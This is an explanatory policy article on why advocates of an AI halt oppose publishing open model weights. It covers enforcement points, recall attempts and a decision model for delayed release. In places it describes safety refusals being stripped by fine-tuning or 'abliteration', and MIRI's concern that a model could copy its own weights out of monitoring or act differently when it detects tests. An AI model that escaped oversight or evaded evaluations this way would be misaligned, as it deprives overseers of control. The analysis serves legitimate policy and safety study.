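# Why advocates of an AI halt oppose the release of open model weights

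## What are open weights, and what would a halt stop?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. The most capable models at any given time are called the frontier. Frontier models are currently closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind them.

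Many people who want governments to stop or limit AI development also want developers to keep the weights of capable models private. Their case depends on what people get when they download a model's weights, and on the stages of a model's development and use at which a law could be enforced.

### How developers make a model

The models in question are mostly language models, which process text as tokens. A token is a word or fragment of a word with its own number in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries (0xkato, 2026, *How LLMs Actually Work*). Given a string of tokens, the model does a long series of multiplications and additions, with the weights as the multipliers, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next.

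The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. The developer's software then shows the model a passage of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal of grammar, fact and method that nobody entered by hand. For a frontier model, this first large run takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet answer questions reliably or carry out tasks.

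Post-training is any training after the first training run. Its forms include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand questions with good answers. Another form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Most current language models share the same basic design, as 0xkato notes, and differ in their data, scale and post-training.

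In 2026 developers get large gains from post-training, which used to be something of a finishing step. When the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 in August, it kept the previous version's base model, according to the business reporter 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*. The company trained that base for longer, on more varied tasks and with more reinforcement learning. By Z.ai's figures, the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, took the same approach in the autumn with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi team describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training.

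Running a trained model is called inference. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Its weights don't change during inference. Much of what a model can accomplish also depends on scaffolding, the software around it, so better scaffolding lets the same weights do more. Scaffolding can include tools such as a web browser, stored notes that serve as memory, a loop that makes the model plan and check its work, or a setup that runs several copies at once.

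Distillation shortens training by using the outputs of one model, usually a stronger one, to train another. It requires access only to the first model's outputs, not its weights, so closed models can be distilled too. Some closed developers forbid this in their terms of service. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that the leading closed laboratories should consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distill their models.

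### What a download gives that a subscription does not

A customer of a closed service sends text and gets text back. The company running the model can refuse the request, record it, suspend the account, or replace the model. It may let customers fine-tune a model, but only on its own machines and under its own rules.

Someone who holds the weights deals with no such company. The public download page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists one command that installs a free program for running models and another that downloads the weights and starts the model. The holder can then put any question to the model without anyone else seeing it. The holder can also copy the weights and pass them on, or train them further. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses this last ability. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training,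 so this habit is stored in the weights, and further training can remove it at little cost. The paper adds that users sometimes weaken it by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose.

People routinely alter the models they download. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) summarised. Most of these are presumably small adjustments to small models, and the count is weak evidence of how far anyone has extended a model's abilities.

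Strictly speaking, an open-weight model is open-source only if its training data and code are also released. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) makes this distinction and lists the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 among those that meet the stricter standard. Such models are the exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe. Without the data and code, nobody can repeat the original training from scratch. This matters less to the dispute over a halt than one might expect, because anyone who has the finished weights doesn't need to repeat the training.

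Most releases also carry a licence. DeepSeek's models and Qwen have standard permissive licences, which allow nearly any use, including resale. Others attach conditions. According to Lambert, Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 once they pass a $20 million threshold, and Z.ai requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Courts have tested few of these clauses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms restrain anyone determined to ignore them, and point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

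The most solid limit is hardware. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights. If each takes up one byte, the model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory just to load, which is more than nine of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. A company or a university can buy or rent that much hardware, but few individuals own it. Quantisation, which rounds the weights so that each takes less space, reduces the memory needed but usually lowers the model's quality to some degree. A model with 27 billion weights, rounded to half a byte each, takes up under 14 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card.

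### Who publishes capable weights

Chinese companies publish most of the strong open-weight models. In September 2026, Hedlin named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service, then put the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which it says customers can run on their own hardware or adapt with their own data. K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models and Ergo leads the American ones, by the scores compared on 3 December in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

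Most of the sizes below come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The figure for Ergo comes from Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | about 2.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1.6 trillion |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1.1 trillion |
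| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab, United States | just under 1 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | about 750 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, United States | about 550 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek, China | 284 billion |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion |

In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open-weight model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while in five of those months the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. These figures come from Hugging Face's summer report, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Most American releases above 100 billion weights in those months were Chinese models that an American company had fine-tuned, quantised or converted to suit its own chips.

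Among models on Hugging Face whose size is known, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The small models include speech recognisers and text classifiers, and nobody proposes a halt because of them. The dispute is about the few models that each of perhaps a dozen developers releases in a year.

### What a halt, a cap or a licence would restrict

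A halt is an enforced stop to the training of more capable general AI models, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. A halt on training alone would leave every existing model in use, but some proposals go further. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis want governments to be able to carry out a coordinated halt on both dangerous development and deployment, which could also cover running existing models.

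A cap is narrower. It sets a legal ceiling on training and leaves everything below the ceiling lawful. Legislators usually state it as an amount of computation, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion weights on one trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction, four to work out the corrections. The total is then

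6 × 10,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so this run would take one chip nearly two years and a thousand chips about 17 hours. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. The total number of operations is the same either way, so a cap limits total FLOP rather than the number of chips or days.

The number of weights is a poor guide to that total because many large models use only some of their weights to process each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights but uses about 6 billion for any one token, and the rule of thumb counts only those 6 billion.

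Under a licensing regime, a developer needs an authority's permission before certain training or certain releases. Such a regime need not forbid anything outright, and its effect depends on what the authority requires. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar approach to publication, in which how openly a model is released depends on how well the developer has shown it to be safe. A flat ban on publishing capable weights would be more severe. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, as Mozilla noted.

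These measures could apply at any of six points: chips, training runs, developers, publication, hosting and use.

Chips are the earliest of these. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised processors, which only a few companies can make. A government can restrict their export, or require owners to register them and report their location. Policy documents often measure a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. If that is right, American law alone would cover most of it.

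Rules on training runs apply to what chip owners do with their chips. These rules are the natural place for a cap, and inspectors or cloud companies could report runs that approach it. The wording would matter a great deal. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both became more capable without a new base model, and a rule that counted only the first large run would have missed those improvements. Rules on developers apply to the organisation, which might, for example, have to hold a licence, or test its models and admit auditors.

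A developer publishes a model by uploading its weights. A law can require the developer to get permission first, or forbid sites such as Hugging Face from accepting the files. After publication, hosting means either storing the weights for download or, in the case of cloud companies, running the model for paying customers. A government can order either kind of host to stop offering a model, and can require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Rules on use prohibit particular acts with a model, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Ordinary criminal law already covers many of these acts.

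With a closed model, most of these places lie inside one company. The firm that trained the model usually also runs it and can see what customers do with it, so a regulator with authority over that firm can control nearly everything that happens to the model. An open-weight release spreads these places among separate parties, often in different countries. Moonshot AI, which trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, answers to the Chinese authorities, while Hugging Face, which stores the files, is an American company. A cloud provider in a third country may run the model for its customers, and a person who runs it on their own servers has no hosting company for a regulator to approach.

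## Who makes the argument, and how does it run?

On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop publishing the weights of its language models, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, later led PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. In her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* (2023), Elmore asked Meta to change its policy before releasing "even more advanced models" with more dangerous capabilities.

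Meta was the obvious target because OpenAI and Google had not released their weights. In February 2023 Meta gave AI researchers access to its first LLaMA models, including the weights, and within weeks somebody leaked them online. Meta later published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download. This history comes from IEEE Spectrum's report on the protest, whose opening appears in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. IEEE Spectrum also noted the opposing view, that people can trust AI only if its developers work in the open.

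Elmore gave her reasons in a press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). She argued that anyone with an internet connection could modify Meta's models and that nobody could recall them "even if it becomes clear the model is unsafe". She wanted governments to treat AI like medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before selling them. She also objected to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said he was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI.

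Most of the notice is about misuse: phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and help with planning biological attacks. None of it is about a pause. The protesters already had two of the ideas the later argument depends on, that nobody can undo a release and that others can alter what they download. They had not yet connected these ideas to a halt. According to DailyAI, one of their banners read "Don't open source doomsday", so at least some of them were thinking about more than fraud and phishing.

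### MIRI: from a rule on release to a halt on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley organisation that works on the risk of people losing control of AI systems smarter than themselves. In early 2024 a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked for public comments on open weights, and MIRI replied in *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024).

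MIRI conceded that the systems of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it counted outside researchers' access to weights as a reason for making those models more open. But it wanted to set a precedent for stronger models, that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that this will not cause significant harm.

The reasoning behind this rule goes beyond misuse. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and tests afterwards cannot rule a capability out. New prompting techniques, scaffolding and fine-tuning extend what existing models can do in ways that are hard to foresee. Publishing the weights lets many more people experiment with such techniques, at a fraction of the original training cost. On this view, releasing a model that passes every test can still be a mistake, because the model may become dangerous later,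 when its developer can no longer take it back.

MIRI expected capable weights to spread unless governments intervened. It compared Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023, with GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022, and concluded that open models might trail the frontier by about two years. The open models of late 2026 are only months behind, so two years was, if anything, an overestimate.

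By November 2025, MIRI's researchers had drafted a proposal for a full halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict research into better methods, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would have to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. If the model's weights had been published, governments would have to find everyone who has a copy and enough chips to run it.

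*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deals directly with released models. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more computation than the draft would permit for a new one, and many of these had public weights. The drafters accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using these models, but they think it feasible to prevent "large modifications to them via post-training". The draft sets a separate, lower limit on further training of any model older than the treaty.

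The draft treaty's training limits apply to every developer, whether or not it releases its models' weights. A company that wanted to release a much stronger open-weight model would already break the treaty by training it.

### PauseAI, ControlAI and *The Compendium*

The October proposal from PauseAI (2024) does not mention open weights. It calls for an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose approval would be required for large training runs. Developers could train general models more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. Deployments would also need the agency's approval, after tests for dangerous capabilities.

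PauseAI does not define deployment. If the word includes publishing weights, every capable open-weight release would need the agency's permission. If it means only offering a service to customers, a developer could lawfully publish a model that nobody had tested. The broader reading fits the proposal's purpose much better, but it is an inference.

Two other measures in PauseAI's proposal would affect open-weight developers more than most. One would make a model's creators liable for crimes that people commit with it, which a company can no longer detect or stop once it has published the weights. The other would limit the publication of more efficient algorithms, partly because "some runtime innovations could drastically change what can be done with existing models". MIRI shares this worry about later techniques, but PauseAI uses it here to argue for limits on publishing algorithms and does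 not mention weights.

PauseAI explains in *Mitigating pause failures* that it would ban only the development of the largest general models, and admits that if one country pauses, others will carry on.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It calls for licensing by national regulators, and for institutions that can withstand rogue development by non-state actors as well as rivalry between governments. People would have those 20 years to work on any model whose weights were already public, so open releases would threaten this plan more than they would a pause of two or three years.

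*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, collects the arguments that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, could end in human extinction. Connor Leahy discussed open models in a Future of Life Institute interview about the document, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). He expected one of the large companies to build AGI first, but said he would not be surprised if open-source developers did. They are numerous and scattered, and they can make strange bets that a big laboratory avoids.

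Leahy then went much further, saying he thought a dedicated group of hackers with a few consumer graphics cards, some laptops and Meta's Llama 3 could already build AGI if they got very lucky. He mentioned open-source work that had surprised him, but declined to identify it. Nobody is known to have built AGI with Llama 3 in the two years since. This is only weak evidence against his claim, because he was describing a lucky accident and expected AGI to arrive by another route.

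### From a ban to no rule at all

Several of the clearest positions on open weights come from people who are not campaigning for a halt. The consultancy Gladstone AI took the strictest position, in a report commissioned by the US State Department. The report recommended a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models, with jail as a possible penalty, according to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*. It also recommended limiting the computing power used for training. Jérémie and Edouard Harris, who wrote the report, expected many in the industry to find the recommendations too harsh.

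A list of policy measures in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also includes limits on release, under the heading of avoiding proliferation. The same heading covers making weights hard to steal. Grouping the two makes sense because a regulator can't recall either a published copy or a stolen one, though a thief often has reasons to keep the copy private.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for a milder position, which is to review open-weight models in the same way as closed ones and ban only those that fail. It takes seriously the objection that an American ban would stop only law-abiding American companies, because copies spread around the world within minutes.

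MIRI's 2024 rule also allows a developer to publish a model if it can be confident about safety. But MIRI holds that nobody yet knows how to establish the limits of a powerful model, so in practice the rule would come close to banning the release of powerful models.

A third approach is to halt frontier training and accept the consequences for open release. The training limits in MIRI's treaty drafts and PauseAI's proposal take this approach. Open-weight developers could not publish stronger models because no one could lawfully train them, but models already released would stay in use. Someone can support this approach without any particular view of open weights.

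Others would leave open weights alone. In July 2026 several large technology companies signed Microsoft's letter supporting them, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used across the US military. Some people who fear open models also take this position, at least for now. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* warns of extreme future risks, but it does not support regulating open-source AI today and expresses hope that alternatives can be found.

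### The argument in four premises

Put together from these statements, the argument against open release under a halt runs as follows.

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.
2. Other people can make the published model more capable.
3. They can do this work outside the reach of the halt.
4. While the halt lasts, their gains would be enough to reach the capabilities that the halt exists to prevent.

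Therefore, a halt must also restrict the release of capable weights.

The claim that release is permanent (premise 1) has support well beyond the campaign for a halt. Thinking Machines Lab, the developer of Inkling, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that "release is irreversible".

An exchange among readers of *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* illustrates the claim about improvement (premise 2). One reader proposed that developers stop publishing models once they can do AI research on their own. Another replied that this would not be enough, because people can draw out a published model's latent abilities much later, after frontier models have acquired them. The second reader cited Meta's Llama-3-405B, which people could by then fine-tune very cheaply on about a thousand examples. If this is right, a test at release measures only what the model can do with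 that year's techniques, and better techniques can later draw more out of the same weights.

Whether the work escapes the halt (premise 3) depends on how the authorities write and enforce the rules. MIRI thinks governments can prevent large post-training runs, so it would deny the premise for those. But its draft allows small training runs without oversight. Its definition of the methods that produce frontier models also excludes techniques such as prompting, which do not change the weights, and much scaffolding would fall outside it too. For anyone who accepts MIRI's view of enforcement, the argument therefore depends on how much people can improve models with small training runs and better software.

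Premise 4 concerns amounts, and a little notation helps. Let *c* be the capability of the best published model when the halt begins, *g*(*T*) the improvement that people outside the regime can add in *T* years, and *d* the level that the halt exists to prevent. The premise then states that

*c* + *g*(*T*) ≥ *d*.

Capability can't really be measured on a single scale, but the inequality shows what people disagree about. Someone may doubt the premise because they think open models start too far behind, outsiders add too little, or the halt will be short.

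The level *d* may also be lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds an AI that can substantially automate AI research, because such a system could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. They also say that a new method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to their agreement, perhaps with little warning. Such a method could make *g*(*T*) jump.

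The argument needs all four premises. If authorities could recall a model, they could wait to act until it proved dangerous. If outsiders could not improve it, or if inspectors could stop them, the model would stay roughly as capable as it was on release. If the gains were too small or too slow, the halt would end before they mattered. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give all four only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The premises are probably not independent, because a discovery that made small training runs much more effective would strengthen both the claim about escaping the rules and the claim about sufficient gains. A false premise would not affect other reasons for restricting release.

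Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that a restriction would make a difference. Leahy's claim about Llama 3 weakens his own side's case on this point. If a few people with consumer hardware could reach AGI from a model that is already public, restricting the next release would come too late to prevent it. The argument is strongest when the inequality is false for the weights already public and true for those that developers are about to publish.

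A similar difficulty arises if outsiders can build capable models without anyone else's weights. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and small groups could eventually train from scratch models they had been unable to download. This is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training.

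### What the argument shares with worries about misuse

People who oppose open weights for fear of terrorists or criminals also rely on the claim that release is permanent. Their argument depends much less on the claim about improvement, because it only requires that a user can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, which adds nothing to its abilities, or that the developer published a base model without that tendency. Their enforcement worry also differs, because it is that nobody can monitor what a person does with a private copy, whether or not any law limits training.

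Only the halt argument relies on premise 4. The misuse argument instead requires the premise that the model gives real help with serious crimes. MIRI suggested testing for this by having a person try to get such help from the model, using every available enhancement. It also wanted separate tests of whether a model could cause serious harm on its own, and warned that a model might recognise those tests and behave differently. The two arguments can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model that excelled at AI research but knew no biology would worry an advocate of a halt more than it would worry a specialist in bioterrorism.

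MIRI had another worry about release that fits neither argument neatly. It feared that a future model might copy its own weights to a place where nobody could monitor it, and thought that small groups running published weights would be less able to prevent this than a major laboratory. This danger comes from carelessness in running a powerful model, and doesn't require a criminal or any further improvement to the model.

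The misuse argument and the halt argument also call for different remedies. Thinking Machines is studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, so that a published model could reason well but be useless for making weapons. It also releases models in stages and supports people who work on defences. If these efforts succeed, they will answer much of the misuse argument. They would do little to answer the halt argument, because halt advocates want to limit general intelligence itself, and a model that had lost only its dangerous knowledge would still give other people a strong base for further work.

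## Can released weights be recalled?

The argument's first premise is that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer has published them. This could mean that nobody can delete every copy, that nobody can cut off lawful access to the model, or that nobody can limit the harm it does. The evidence is strong for the claim about copies and mixed for the one about lawful access. For the claim about harm, the evidence varies by model.

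### Where the copies go

Everyone who downloads a model from Hugging Face has a complete copy, which the developer cannot switch off. Cloud companies put copies on their own servers to sell access. Other people repost the files on other sites, called mirrors, or share them by torrent. In a torrent, the downloaders' computers pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

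Volunteers usually publish quantised versions within days of a model's release. Rounding the weights changes the files, so a host that searches for exact duplicates of the original will miss these versions, as well as fine-tuned ones. One popular alteration, "abliteration", changes the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

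Storing a model is also far cheaper than running it. Few individuals own enough chips to run GLM-5.3, but its files fit on a single external hard drive. Someone who cannot afford the chips today can keep the files and run the model when chips are cheaper.

### Attempts to take weights back

The best-known attempt to recall released weights followed the 2023 leak of LLaMA, which Meta had licensed only to approved researchers. Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files in early March. CyberScoop found that LLaMA was soon available through several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

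Meta did not deny the leak and began asking websites to remove the model. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights there. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download LLaMA. Because Meta alleged that most copies of the repository infringed its rights too, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

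A single letter therefore got several hundred pages removed from GitHub, one of the world's main code-sharing sites, but it had no effect on the torrents, which did not depend on GitHub. The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Someone set out in a GitHub post to draft a counterclaim, on the grounds that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data.

Meta could at least say that it had never licensed LLaMA to the public. A company that withdraws a model after releasing it openly is in a weaker position, and Microsoft has done this twice. In 2024 its researchers released WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

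The second case involved deliberate misuse. In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of realistic speech. In early September it removed the code because, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It also deleted the largest version of the model from Hugging Face. A developer who had saved the code and weights announced the backup on PyPI (2025), a site that distributes Python software. Another copy is on Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* page, whose owner argues that Microsoft's original licence, which permits nearly any use, still applies to the weights. If that is right, Microsoft could not do what Meta did and use copyright against the copies. A government that wanted them removed would need to pass its own law.

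These cases probably overstate how often withdrawal fails, since deleting a model that nobody wanted doesn't make the news. But advocates of a halt worry about the models that many people want. For those, the claim that nobody can delete every copy is about as well supported as such a claim can be. Even if every known holder agreed to delete the files, no inspector could confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

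### What a ban could still reach

Hosts and cloud companies are much easier to find than private copies. Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown University professor writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that people who want a dangerous open-weight model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies. A ban, he says, would push the model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary businesses as other goods on the dark web. He points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though criminals ignore the bans.

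This is a good argument about ordinary businesses. A bank or a hospital will not build its software on a model that its lawyers have forbidden, and even a narrower rule can deter companies. The defence bill before the US Senate in October 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying or using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers, along with "derivative models", including fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions. No general commercial ban exists, but Zhou expects that such rules may lead companies with government customers to rely less on Chinese models (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

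Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that nobody can withdraw published weights, but in July 2026 he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones. He worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, which legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out. MacCarthy would reply that attackers need hosts and servers too. Which of them is right depends partly on the size of the model. An attacker would probably have to rent chips to run a model with a trillion weights, but could run a small enough model on a home graphics card.

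Both men think the main difficulty lies abroad. MacCarthy says the enforcement problem is offshore facilities, companies and customers, and he proposes cooperating with China. He thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if it required a safety review before any model could be sold in the American market. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, and says it would have to be global to work. Until there is some agreement, foreign hosts, such as the large model-sharing site Alibaba runs in China, could still offer files that Hugging Face had been ordered to remove.

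The US government has also been reluctant to use its existing powers. By June 2026, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Zhou found that in October the administration still had not acted against Chinese open-weight developers.

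Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "withdraw or recall the model". A provider can do so within minutes if the model is closed. If the weights have been released, the provider can take down its own download page and stop selling access, but it cannot retrieve the copies others have downloaded.

In 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models designed to imitate real people, citing new legislation and pressure from payment companies. Users had made sexual images with these models without the consent of the people shown. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* treated the ban as a serious setback for the people making those images. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI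 Models of Real People*.

The ban may still have done some good. When thousands of casual users each do some damage, every obstacle that deters some of them reduces the total. This also applies to a voice generator that people use for impersonation and fraud, but not to a model that could help one small group cause a catastrophe, because the group needs only one copy and has a strong reason to look for it.

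The danger that concerns advocates of a halt is closer to the second kind. They fear that somebody will develop a published model into something much more capable, and a single skilled, well-equipped group would be enough to do it. A ban on commercial use would still reduce this danger a little by removing much of the money and engineering that goes into improving the model. But it would not stop a laboratory that already has the files and operates in a country outside the halt.

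### A decision that nobody can reverse

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first major open-weight model to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous and *D* the harm it does if so. Let *b* be the benefit of one month of access to the model, and *T* the number of months before newer models make it obsolete. Suppose *m* months of waiting would settle whether the model is dangerous.

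A developer that releases the model now can expect a net benefit of

*bT* − *pD*.

A developer that waits will release the model only if it turns out to be safe, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. It will then have *T* − *m* useful months left, so it can expect

(1 − *p*)*b*(*T* − *m*).

Waiting is better when the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to

*pD* > *bm* + *pb*(*T* − *m*).

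The left side is the expected harm that waiting avoids. On the right, *bm* is the benefit lost during the wait, and *pb*(*T* − *m*) is the later benefit lost if the model proves dangerous and stays private.

With a 2% chance of danger, a useful life of 24 months and a wait of 6 months, the right side is 6 + 0.02 × 18 = 6.36, measured in months of benefit (so *b* = 1). Dividing by 0.02 gives 318, so waiting is better if the harm would outweigh 318 months of the model's benefit, which is about 13 times the good it would do in its useful life.

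A developer that had to choose between releasing now and never releasing would hold back only if the harm were much larger, because *pD* exceeds *bT* only when *D* is above 1,200. If the harm is 600, releasing now is worth 24 − 12 = 12 and never releasing is worth nothing, but waiting is worth 0.98 × 18 = 17.64. So it can make sense to delay a release even if it is worth making on present evidence.

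Waiting has this advantage only because nobody can undo the release. If the developer could recall every copy after six months, before any harm had occurred, it could publish at once, collect the first six months of benefit, and recall the model if it proved dangerous. That would always be better than waiting, however large *D* was.

Waiting has no advantage if the developer learns nothing from it. After six months, *p* and *D* are unchanged, and the developer has lost six months of benefit. It should release the model immediately if *D* is below 1,200 and never release it if *D* is above that. Waiting can still help if other people can use the delay to reduce the danger, for example by repairing software that the model could help to attack.

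Real tests fall somewhere in between. If six months of testing would catch half of all dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, *p*/2 replaces *p* in the inequality and the threshold rises from 318 to 618. MIRI would expect testing to do worse, because it thinks later techniques can bring out abilities that no test at release would find. On that view, a short delay does little to show whether a model is dangerous, and the main choice is whether to publish at all.

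Other developers' models also complicate the calculation, because *D* should include only the harm that this release adds. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned a version to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this baseline a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. If every developer compares its model with what is already public, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and many small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

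Many advocates of a halt think the harm could be human extinction, so the exact value of *D* hardly matters to them. If *D* is a million months of benefit, waiting is better whenever *p*, the chance that a particular release leads to the disaster, is above about six in a million. They therefore disagree with open-weight developers mostly about *p*.

### Limiting what a release contains

Even if nobody can take the weights back, a developer can still try to control what is in them. One approach is tamper resistance, which means training a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore an ability the developer has suppressed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can undo the existing techniques with only several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This is probably because post-training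 tends to hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back.

To keep dangerous knowledge out from the start, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that touched on the biology of dangerous pathogens before training several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a keyword list to find suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them to reduce mistakes. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, which was more than ten times better than the methods applied after training.

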